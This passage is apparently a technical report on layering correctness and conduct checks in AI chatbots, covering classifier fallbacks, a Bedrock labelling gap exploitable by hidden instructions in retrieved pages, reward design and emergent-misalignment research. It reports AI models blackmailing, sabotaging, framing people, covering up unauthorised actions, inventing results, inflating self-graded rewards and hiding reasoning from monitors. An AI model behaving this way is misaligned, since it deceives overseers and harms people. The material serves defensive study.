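The flagged tasks may have been harder, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 allows a cleaner comparison because it is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. The developer paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that, in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because of cybersecurity safeguards, on tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity. A conduct check can therefore lower a product's accuracy even though it doesn't test for truth.

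One flag can also affect later answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a switch, the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. If a voter's question about a virus is flagged, Opus, the weaker model, may also answer their next question about a registration deadline. The number of affected answers can therefore be higher than the number of flags.

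Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first also had a hidden safeguard, which weakened the model's answers when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development. After researchers objected, Anthropic told Fortune that it would instead visibly send these requests to Opus 4.8 and give developers who use the API a reason. Hidden weakening is a poor choice for any pipeline with a correctness check, because the correctness team would see more mistakes and be unable to trace them to a conduct verdict.

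Anthropic has since reduced the false flags. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow more harmless uses and then retrained it, after which biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in the company's tests. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that some users of Fable 5.1 could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The November version, Fable 5.2, still has safeguards in both areas, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

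A company that copies this design has to check the fallback model too. paddo notes that in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. The fallback can also refuse or run out of capacity. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns developers that if the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal.

### The order of the checks

A verdict applies only to the text that was checked. In one of Microsoft's examples of automatic correction, a medical summary gives the patient's name as Kevin, but the source gives it as Jane. The service rewrites the sentence as "The patient name is Jane." A doctor would want this correction, but in a product that must keep patients' names private, it would insert a real name after the privacy check had run on the draft.

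The conduct check should therefore run on the text that the user will receive. A pipeline that corrects answers could work in this order:

1. Screen the request, and block or reroute it if necessary.
2. Write a draft and run both checks on it at the same time.
3. If the conduct check flags the draft, withhold it, unless the policy says that correcting a fact would remove the harm.
4. If the draft needs only a factual correction, rewrite it.
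5. Run both checks again on the new text.
6. After a second failure, stop rewriting and send a fixed reply, such as a link to the state election office.

Running both checks at the same time in step 2 saves time. If the conduct check takes 0.3 seconds and the correctness check takes 0.8, the user waits 0.8 seconds for them instead of 1.1.

The correctness check has to run again after a safety edit, because the edit can change the facts. For instance, deleting a dangerous detail from medical advice might also delete the condition under which the advice holds. An answer from a fallback model needs a correctness check as well, since a less capable model may make more mistakes.

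### Streamed answers

Many chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. A conduct classifier can stop an answer partway through, but a correctness check needs at least a complete claim, and it may need the whole answer to notice an omission. The voter may have read the wrong deadline and closed the page before the check finds the mistake.

The company can hold the whole answer until it has been checked, hold and check one sentence at a time, or show the text immediately and correct it later. At 50 tokens a second, a model needs six seconds to write a 300-token answer, which is a noticeable wait if the whole answer is held. Holding a 25-token sentence adds half a second, plus the time for the check. A reasonable compromise is to stream ordinary conversation but hold complete answers on subjects such as voting, where a person may act on the first date they see.

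In Anthropic's API, if a classifier stops a streamed answer midway and the developer has set up a fallback model, that model continues from the text already shown. The correctness check should then cover the combined text, because the fallback model may build an explanation on an early error by the first model. Without streaming, the fallback model starts again without the partial answer.

If the developer has no fallback, the application should discard the partial answer. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also tells developers to remove or rephrase the flagged turn before continuing, because otherwise the refusals will persist. If the flagged turn stays in the conversation, a single false block can stop a user from getting answers to later, harmless questions.

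### A gap between checks in Amazon Bedrock

Two checks that work well separately can leave a gap when a company combines them. Bedrock's grounding check requires the developer to label the source text and the user's question. According to AWS's documentation, these labels also determine whether Bedrock's other filters check the text for harmful content, forbidden topics and words, sensitive information, and attempts to manipulate the model.

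| Label | How the grounding check uses the text | Do the other filters read it? |
|---|---|---|
| `grounding_source` only | As the source | No |
| `query` only | As the user's question | No |
| `grounding_source` and `guard_content` | As the source | Yes |
| `query` and `guard_content` | As the user's question | Yes |
| `guard_content` only, or no label | As the answer to check | Yes |

These rules apply to the Converse and ApplyGuardrail interfaces. In the older Invoke interface, developers put tags around the text, and the source tag has to go inside a `guardContent` tag. If they use any `guardContent` tags, the other filters skip all untagged text too.

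Suppose an election chatbot retrieves a web page with a hidden instruction to tell voters from one party that the deadline has passed. If the developer labels the page only as a grounding source, the filter for manipulation attempts never scans it. The model may follow the instruction, and the grounding check may pass the false answer because the page supports it. The harm filters still scan the answer, but they are unlikely to catch a wrong date.

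The gap could matter even more for the user's question. A developer who labels the question only as a query, to turn on the relevance score, also exempts it from the filters meant to stop harmful requests.

Adding the second label closes the gap, though it may increase false blocks. For example, a news article about an assault could trigger a violence filter even if the chatbot only summarises it. Anthropic accepts that risk with Fable 5. Its classifiers check files, search results and text from connected applications, so Anthropic warns users that content they didn't type can trigger a block.

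A developer can test for the gap in a few minutes by putting a forbidden word in a source document and checking whether the word filter flags it. The test is worth repeating with the word in the user's question, and after any change to how the application builds its requests.

### Testing the whole pipeline

A test of the whole pipeline needs the same kind of sample as a test of joint and separate calls, with every answer labelled for both truth and harm. In the invented example, 5,000 random answers would include only about four that are true and harmful and one that is false and harmful, so the company should collect or write a few hundred of each kind. With about 250 of each, it can measure a miss rate of around 20% to within five percentage points.

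The next step is to run the correctness check alone, the conduct check alone, and then the complete pipeline with its rewriting, rerouting and streaming turned on. The first two runs show which check makes each mistake and whether the two checks miss the same answers. If each check misses 40 of 200 answers that are both false and harmful, and 24 of those misses are the same answers, the correlation between their misses is 0.5 and the company should not count on one check to back up the other.

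The complete run shows problems that neither check has on its own, such as a correction that adds private information. What counts as a mistake depends on the kind of answer:

| Kind of answer | Right outcome | Miss | False block |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and harmless | Release it unchanged | Not possible | The pipeline withholds it or replaces it with a worse answer |
| False and harmless | Correct it | The error reaches the user | The pipeline refuses to answer |
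| True and harmful | Withhold it | The harmful content reaches the user, with or without a warning | Not possible |
| False and harmful | Correct it if the error causes the harm, and otherwise withhold it | The false deadline or the dangerous recipe reaches the user | The pipeline refuses when a correction would have been enough |

To estimate the effect on real users, the company can weight the rates in each row by that row's share of traffic.

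Confirming a false-block rate as low as 0.05% at the usual 95% confidence level takes at least about 6,000 harmless answers with no false blocks, so a few hundred are not enough. A shadow deployment on 100,000 ordinary answers is easier, because people need to review only the flagged ones. At a rate of 0.05%, about 50 flags would be false.

If the pipeline reroutes requests, the company should follow Vals AI's example and report the pipeline's accuracy twice, once with the fallback model's answers included and once with every rerouted request counted as a failure. The first figure is the accuracy users get, and the difference between the two shows how much of it depends on the fallback model.

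The log should record which model wrote each answer and which check changed it. Ordinary error monitoring won't reveal this, because Anthropic's API returns a refusal as a successful response. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how some testers of Fable 5 had to search separate log entries to find out which tasks Opus had answered. The article also notes that Anthropic can retune its classifiers at any time, so a company that relies on a provider's conduct check should repeat the test regularly, even if it has changed nothing itself.

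## Training both standards into the model

The checks described so far act on a prompt or an answer while the product is running. In integrated training, the company uses its graders before release, as reward models. "Separate" here refers to the training signal. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model towards answers that earn a higher reward, and the reward for each answer must be a single number, so a developer who scores truth and harm separately still has to combine the scores.

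### Separate reward models before GPT-5

DeepMind trained Sparrow, a research chatbot from 2022, with two kinds of reward model. Preference models predicted which answer a person would choose, and a rule model estimated whether an answer broke any of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats. Training added the scores together, so a high preference score could offset a broken rule.

Meta kept the signals further apart in Llama 2 (2023), with one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety. Training used only the safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15, and only the helpfulness score otherwise.

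Safe RLHF, a research method from 2023, had people label helpfulness and harm separately. Its developers trained a reward model on the first set of labels and a cost model on the second. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × average cost

and raises λ whenever the average cost is over a fixed limit. Because the limit applies to the average, a few very harmful answers can be offset by many harmless ones.

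None of the three systems scored truth separately. Raters could give an answer a lower helpfulness score if they noticed a factual error, but they could also miss a plausible error and rate the answer helpful.

Later methods combined helpfulness and safety more closely. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes a single reward model covering different capabilities. For GPT-4, OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards, which divide the written policy into clauses and score answers against them. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents safe-completion training, the method used for GPT-5, as a deeper integration of the two goals.

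### How safe-completion training works

OpenAI trained its earlier models either to comply fully with a request or to refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same information about igniting fireworks from a distance. o3, which had refusal training, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Given the engineering version, GPT-5 withheld the figures, referred the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered a circuit template without numbers.

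Safe-completion training judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. In the first stage, a model writes example answers with the relevant policy in its prompt, and a second model filters out the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains on these examples with the policy text removed, so that the model learns to apply the policy without seeing it. The examples teach three kinds of response:

- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
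- high-level guidance, if the policy restricts the details;
- a refusal with a short reason and some alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with two reward models, which both read the prompt and the final answer. One gives a safety score *s*, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The other gives a helpfulness score *h*, also from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering useful alternatives and a well-explained refusal. The reward is their product:

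*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose answer A gives the user everything they asked for but badly violates the policy (*h* = 1.0, *s* = 0.2), while answer B helps only a little and violates the policy slightly (*h* = 0.3, *s* = 0.8). The choice between them depends on how the company combines the two scores.

| Rule for combining the scores | Answer A | Answer B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.55 | A |
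| Llama 2's rule, ordinary prompt | 1.00 | 0.30 | A |
| Llama 2's rule, prompt tagged as risky | 0.20 | 0.80 | B |
| Product | 0.20 | 0.24 | B |

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives a severe violation a reward of zero, however helpful it is, whereas averaging them could still give it 0.5. A bare refusal also gets a low reward because it scores low on helpfulness. Training therefore encourages the model to find a safe way to help.

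OpenAI describes the aim as maximising helpfulness within safety constraints, but multiplying *h* by *s* does not strictly enforce those constraints. A fully compliant answer with *h* = 0.6 scores 0.60, while a mild violation with *h* = 0.8 and *s* = 0.8 scores 0.64, so training would favour the violation. A company that wants an absolute rule on some subject would have to set *s* to 0 for every violation of that rule, or enforce it with a component outside the model.

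OpenAI also changed its rule on wrongdoing, which used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions. It now depends on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car-theft methods, but it should refuse even that to a user who says they intend to cause harm.

### OpenAI's comparisons with refusal training

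Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training setup the same. Human reviewers, who were not shown OpenAI's policy, compared the two on 2,000 ChatGPT prompts related to illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's in 30%, and the rest were ties.

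The main gain was in helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues describe the safety scores as matching, though a third fewer answers were in the worst safety category. Automated grading of answers to about 9,000 prompts gave a similar result, with better safety on *dual-use* requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Safety was slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit acts, but the additional failures were probably less severe.

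Helpfulness rose most on malicious requests, by more than one point on a four-point scale. Part of that gain reflects the grading scale, on which a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2. A model that explains its refusals will score higher even if it gives the user nothing they asked for.

The experiment tested the whole method at once, including the three kinds of response and the new reward. It didn't compare multiplying the scores with averaging them, so the argument for multiplying is based on arithmetic.

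The comparison between OpenAI's released models is weaker evidence for the method, because GPT-5 Thinking and o3 also differ in architecture, training data and general capability. Reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking's answer was more helpful in 56% of comparisons, and o3's in 32%.

GPT-5's failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, an automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An owner who tracks only the number of unsafe answers would miss this difference.

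The faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 had more mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this version was safer than GPT-4o on requests about illicit acts, which OpenAI attributes to safe-completion training, but did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. After manual review, OpenAI judged the sexual exploitation failures to be low in severity.

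### An independent test

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each in a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version. The score resembles OpenAI's reward. It measures helpfulness from 0 to 1 and is zero for any unsafe answer. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. Malicious requests leave little room for safe help, so no model could come close to 1 overall, but GPT-5.4 reached only 0.63 on the dual-use versions.

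Uppaal and colleagues asked each dual-use question in five slightly different ways. On average, all five answers were safe for 53% of the questions and all five were unsafe for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording. A company that tests only one phrasing of each risky question will miss this variation.

The study also casts doubt on high-level guidance, one of the three responses that safe-completion training teaches:

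| Response to a dual-use request | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level answer on the topic requested | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Leaving out the steps of a procedure doesn't make an answer safe if it still explains which weakness to exploit. Turning the request into a safer task worked much better. But the models chose how to respond, so they may have given high-level answers to the most dangerous questions. The table therefore doesn't prove that switching an answer from one type to another would make it safer.

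Uppaal and colleagues showed models only the prompt and asked whether it called for an unrestricted answer, a limited one or a refusal. GPT-5.4 often chose a limited answer or a refusal for prompts it had already answered unsafely. This is a good reason to keep a separate judging call even when the judge is the same model, because the model may apply a rule better when judging than when writing.

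These results compare models, so they can't show how much safe-completion training contributed to GPT-5.4's lead. GPT-5.4 also generated the test prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, another of the tested models, graded all the answers. On dual-use requests, Claude's harm ratings differed from the human average by 0.78 points on a scale of 0 to 3, while a single human rater differed from the others by 0.56.

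### What the reward leaves out

Neither *h* nor *s* measures truth. Yuan and colleagues define helpfulness as fulfilling the user's task or supporting the user's wellbeing and goals. A grader may lower *h* for a false answer, but it will reward a fluent one if it lacks the facts to detect the error.

Suppose a grader scores three replies to the Michigan voter. The correct deadline and the wrong one look equally useful to the grader, so both get *h* = 0.9. A reply that admits the model isn't sure and links to the state election office gets 0.6. If all three have a safety score of 1, the model gets a higher reward for guessing than for sending the voter to the right page.

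Conduct training can lead a model to give false answers. In preliminary work published in *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy on two-choice questions fell from 100% to 48% when the user stated a harmful intention.

A company could multiply the other two scores by a third score for truth, but the mistakes of the verifier that assigns it would then affect training. If the verifier wrongly flags a quarter of sound claims, the model may learn to avoid the kinds of claims it flags, including true ones.

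OpenAI worked on factual errors separately. According to the system card, it trained the GPT-5 models to browse effectively for current information and to make fewer errors when relying on what they had learned. The card gives results for this work but no formula for the reward. In tests with browsing on and prompts typical of ChatGPT, gpt-5-thinking gave 78% fewer answers with a major factual error than o3, and the faster model gave 44% fewer than GPT-4o.

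An LLM judge with web access found those errors. Human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims, and when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the judge tended to have correctly identified an error. The reductions are large enough that grading mistakes probably don't explain them. But the models differ in many ways, so the figures don't isolate the effect of training for truth.

Training can reduce errors by teaching a model more facts or by teaching it when to abstain. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, separates the two. The last column below is what remains after the right and wrong answers:

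| Model, without web access | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The mini model got slightly fewer questions right than its predecessor, but it gave about a third as many wrong answers because it declined about half the questions. It was right on 46% of the questions it answered, compared with 24% for its predecessor. This is a major improvement for a product that can look up answers the model lacks.

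### Rewards for abstaining

The reward for an abstention determines how confident a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*k*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. That is better than abstaining when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If the penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) is 0, the model should always guess. TruthRL, a training method from 2025, gives different rewards to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. With scores of 1, −1 and 0, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure. For questions about voting deadlines, a company might set *k* at 9, so that the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

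The method works only as well as the model can estimate *p*. Researchers are still working out when rewards for checkable answers teach a model to bluff. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines how to predict this.

### Separate rewards for honesty

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with other signals for some failures that fit neither check. To reduce sycophancy, it scored answers for how sycophantic they were and used the score as a reward. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was less common with the faster GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

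OpenAI also rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do a task. OpenAI gave the model coding jobs with an obstacle it couldn't remove, web tools that returned errors, and questions that depended on deleted information. Earlier models had often invented a result in such cases. The voter-registration table with two states missing and no note of the gap is a similar failure.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
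|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers: coding task with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers: broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers: question about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Abstained when it should have: unanswerable questions | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was large on the first three tests, which closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench, the public benchmark in the last row, covers a wider range of ill-posed and unanswerable questions, and GPT-5 still failed to abstain in nearly half the cases where it should have. The tests measure different things, but the results suggest that the model learned to handle broken tools and missing files better than it learned to recognise when a question has no answer.

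OpenAI's work on *confessions* separates the honesty signal more completely. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which OpenAI rewards for honesty regardless of how well the model did the task. The trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour. In the election example, the model might give its table of forty-eight states and then confess that two websites failed to load, but the voter would still need a pipeline that acts on the confession.

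If admitting a fault lowered the reward for the main answer, the model would have a reason to hide the fault. Letting the model's own grade set its reward is also risky. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested models that answered a question and then graded their own answer. When the grade determined the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. When the instructions were the same but the reward was based on the true answer, reward and accuracy remained linked. How much the reward was inflated depended on the task. Asking a model to assess itself during training is therefore fairly safe as long as the assessment doesn't set its reward.

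Confession training changes the same weights that produce ordinary answers, so the two rewards have overlapping effects even when they are kept separate. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the adapter can't alter those answers, so it has no side effects on them but also can't make them more honest.

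A related method, Self-Report Fine-Tuning, trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. The effect carried over to adversarial tests, where the models admitted hidden goals. Truthfulness about facts and honesty about conduct may therefore be less separate inside a model than in a company that assigns them to different teams.

### Trained-in safety compared with added classifiers

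Sharma and colleagues tested how much Anthropic's classifiers add to a model that already has harmlessness training. In one experiment, 14% of attacks on the model without classifiers succeeded. In another, the model without classifiers blocked 14% of attacks and the other 86% succeeded.

| Attacks that succeeded | Without harmlessness training | With harmlessness training | With training and classifiers |
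|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of prompts from paid human testers | 16% | 14% | 0.5% |
| Automated attacks seeking information about chemical weapons | All, by selection | 86% | Under 5% |

The human testers had often reworded their questions until the answers were no longer very dangerous, which explains the low success rate even against a model with no harmlessness training. For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues kept only attacks that worked on such a model. Allowing for that difference, the two experiments agree quite well. Harmlessness training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that worked without it in the first experiment and one in seven in the second. The classifiers stopped most of the rest, though the prototype in the first row also blocked far too much ordinary traffic.

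These experiments are a hard test for training, since the attacks came from people and programs trying to defeat it. The experiments also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking avoided unsafe answers at least 99.5% of the time when tested with a set of known attack techniques, but this doesn't measure how it would do against new ones. OpenAI also activated safeguards beyond training for GPT-5 because it treated the model as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

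An outside classifier is clearly worth having for a rule where one successful attack could do great damage. Few users will work as hard to get a model to break milder rules, such as those on rude or sexual content, so training may be enough for those. Sharma and colleagues didn't test for truth, so their results don't show how much a correctness check would add to a model trained to be accurate.

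### How far the training generalises

Training can cover only a sample of the situations a model will encounter. OpenAI acknowledges that training for every situation gets harder as people use AI in more ways, and that a model may appear aligned in internal tests but behave differently in a product.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied what kind of training carries over. Their main tests were fictional workplace scenarios in which a model could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often it took the bait:

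| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with the reasoning | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

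Examples of good behaviour had little effect unless they included the reasons for it. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only comments, yet this data worked as well as 28 times as much text from scenarios like the test. The quality of the responses also mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution.

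A low misbehaviour score on the original test can be misleading, because training on similar scenarios lowered that score without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. If a conduct team supplies both the training examples and the test, the score may improve while the product barely changes.

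Documents can also teach a model principles before it sees any example conversations. In one experiment, training on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents that taught different rulebooks, then on identical example conversations. The models could end up with different values. An auditor who inspects only the example conversations may therefore miss part of what shaped the model.

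Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvements from the documents survived later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning also trained for harmlessness, so the experiment didn't test whether long training for coding or other skills would weaken the effect. The researchers also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides further support. AI agents devised training methods for ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, one at a time. The best methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that the study's audits only approximate real use, and that the study didn't test whether the gains last through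 extensive training on other tasks.

A more recent assessment from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

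Both accounts describe training on narrow examples as unreliable. Kutasov and colleagues show that better data can carry over to quite different tests, but they worked mostly with older models and a small set of scenarios. Lindsey describes a wider range of behaviour in newer models, but is summarising the team's experience rather than reporting a controlled experiment. Lindsey's later account deserves more weight for a company deciding whether it can remove its outside checks, because that decision depends on how the model behaves in situations it wasn't trained for.

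Reading a model's written reasoning may not fill the gap. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is therefore putting more work into monitors that read a model's internal activations.

Changes to a product can also expose gaps in training. Kutasov and colleagues attribute Claude 4's misbehaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test scenarios gave the model tools and let it act. Adding descriptions of unused tools to some of the training chats produced a small but significant improvement. A company that lets its election chatbot send emails or fill in registration forms should retest the chatbot's behaviour, even if the underlying model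 is the same.

Models generalise facts differently from conduct. A model can learn a general habit of looking up deadlines or admitting doubt, but learning Michigan's deadline does not help it know Ohio's.

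## How correcting one kind of error changes the other

Retraining a chatbot to fix factual errors can also change its conduct, and training it to behave better can make it less accurate. Suppose an election chatbot gives too many wrong deadlines. After a company retrains it on corrected answers, it may also respond differently to requests about weapons, even if the new training data never mentioned them.

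Most of the evidence comes from experiments that trained models on new data, and some from altering a model's internal activations while it runs. An outside filter doesn't change the answering model, so it can't cause such side effects unless the company also trains the model on the filter's decisions.

### Steering a model towards truthful answers

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They found a direction in its activations associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. They measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and used Llama Guard 3 to count its unsafe answers to harmful requests from two benchmarks, AdvBench and StrongReject.

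| Strength of steering towards truth | TruthfulQA accuracy | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

At steering strength 2, accuracy rose by about one point, and unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from about 4 in 500 to 11 in 500. Between strengths 2 and 3, accuracy rose by less than five points, while unsafe answers rose by 26 points on one benchmark and 38 on the other. A team that tested only mild steering would badly underestimate the risk of stronger steering. Two published methods for making models more truthful, ITI and TruthX, had the same side effect, so it isn't limited to this one direction.

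Mahmoud and colleagues trace the effect to attention heads, small components that move information between the words of a text. They turned down each head in turn and measured how the probabilities of right and wrong answers changed. Some heads favoured wrong answers. In a similar comparison on harmful requests, the researchers found heads that favoured refusing, and the two groups overlapped. Steering towards truth weakened heads in both groups. The researchers suspect that heavy safety training caused the overlap by teaching the model to suppress knowledge.

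Their remedy applies to fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits the activity of the shared heads into simpler features, some of which relate only to refusing. Each training step then leaves those features alone:

new update = original update − the part that would change the refusal features

Mahmoud and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the model on common-sense questions. A standard fine-tuning method raised unsafe answers on AdvBench from 0.8% to 2.9%, while the remedy kept them at 0.6%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA was 33.2% with the standard method and 36.5% with the remedy. However, the remedy used 200 harmful prompts that the standard method didn't, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment didn't test whether the remedy prevents the damage from steering.

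We can learn little about most products from these results, because few companies steer a model's activations. A company that improves accuracy by giving its chatbot better sources doesn't modify these heads.

### Training on false answers

Training a model to give bad answers on one subject can make it misbehave on many others, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call *emergent misalignment*. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those recommending violence or saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. After the same kind of training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned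 answers about 50% of the time.

The effect disappeared when the user in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong answers, which are closer than insecure code to the false statements that a correctness check looks for. They generated questions on eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training on any set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and training on the correct sets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained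 on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find and remove from training data.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers, it became misaligned even though the grader supplied only a score, not example text. A reward model that consistently scored wrong answers above correct ones could therefore harm a chatbot's conduct as well as its accuracy.

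Newer models are also susceptible. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the advice, or about 300 examples, produced roughly the same rate. Every Qwen and Llama model they tested also became misaligned. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose original training included more favourable text about AI were no better protected against bad medical or financial advice.

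### How much bad data it takes

A company is unlikely to train a model only on wrong answers, and mixing in good ones reduces misalignment. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the dataset was insecure. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six small models trained on half bad advice and half ordinary chat. Only one showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

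But dilution can hide the problem from a test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned, even when the mixture was 90% insecure code. But when instructed to answer in a template that looked like code, a model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. If an election chatbot's wrong training answers were all tables of deadlines, its misbehaviour might likewise appear mainly when someone asks for a table.

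Ordinary human mistakes seem less dangerous than answers a model wrote to be wrong. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real people's poor answers to maths and general questions. The models became somewhat incoherent, but those that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. A company should still correct such errors for accuracy, but a few honest mistakes in its data probably won't change its chatbot's character.

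A guard model can help clean training data. Paulo and colleagues mixed equal amounts of good and bad advice and scored each example with WildGuard. It separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, so filtering by its scores could raise or lower misalignment. When all the advice was bad, however, removing the 20% that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Even removing the 20% that contributed most to misalignment, according to a method that analyses the trained model, lowered the rate only from 45% to 40%. A filter therefore has to remove nearly all of the bad advice. WildGuard might also do much worse on errors that don't look harmful, such as a wrong registration deadline.

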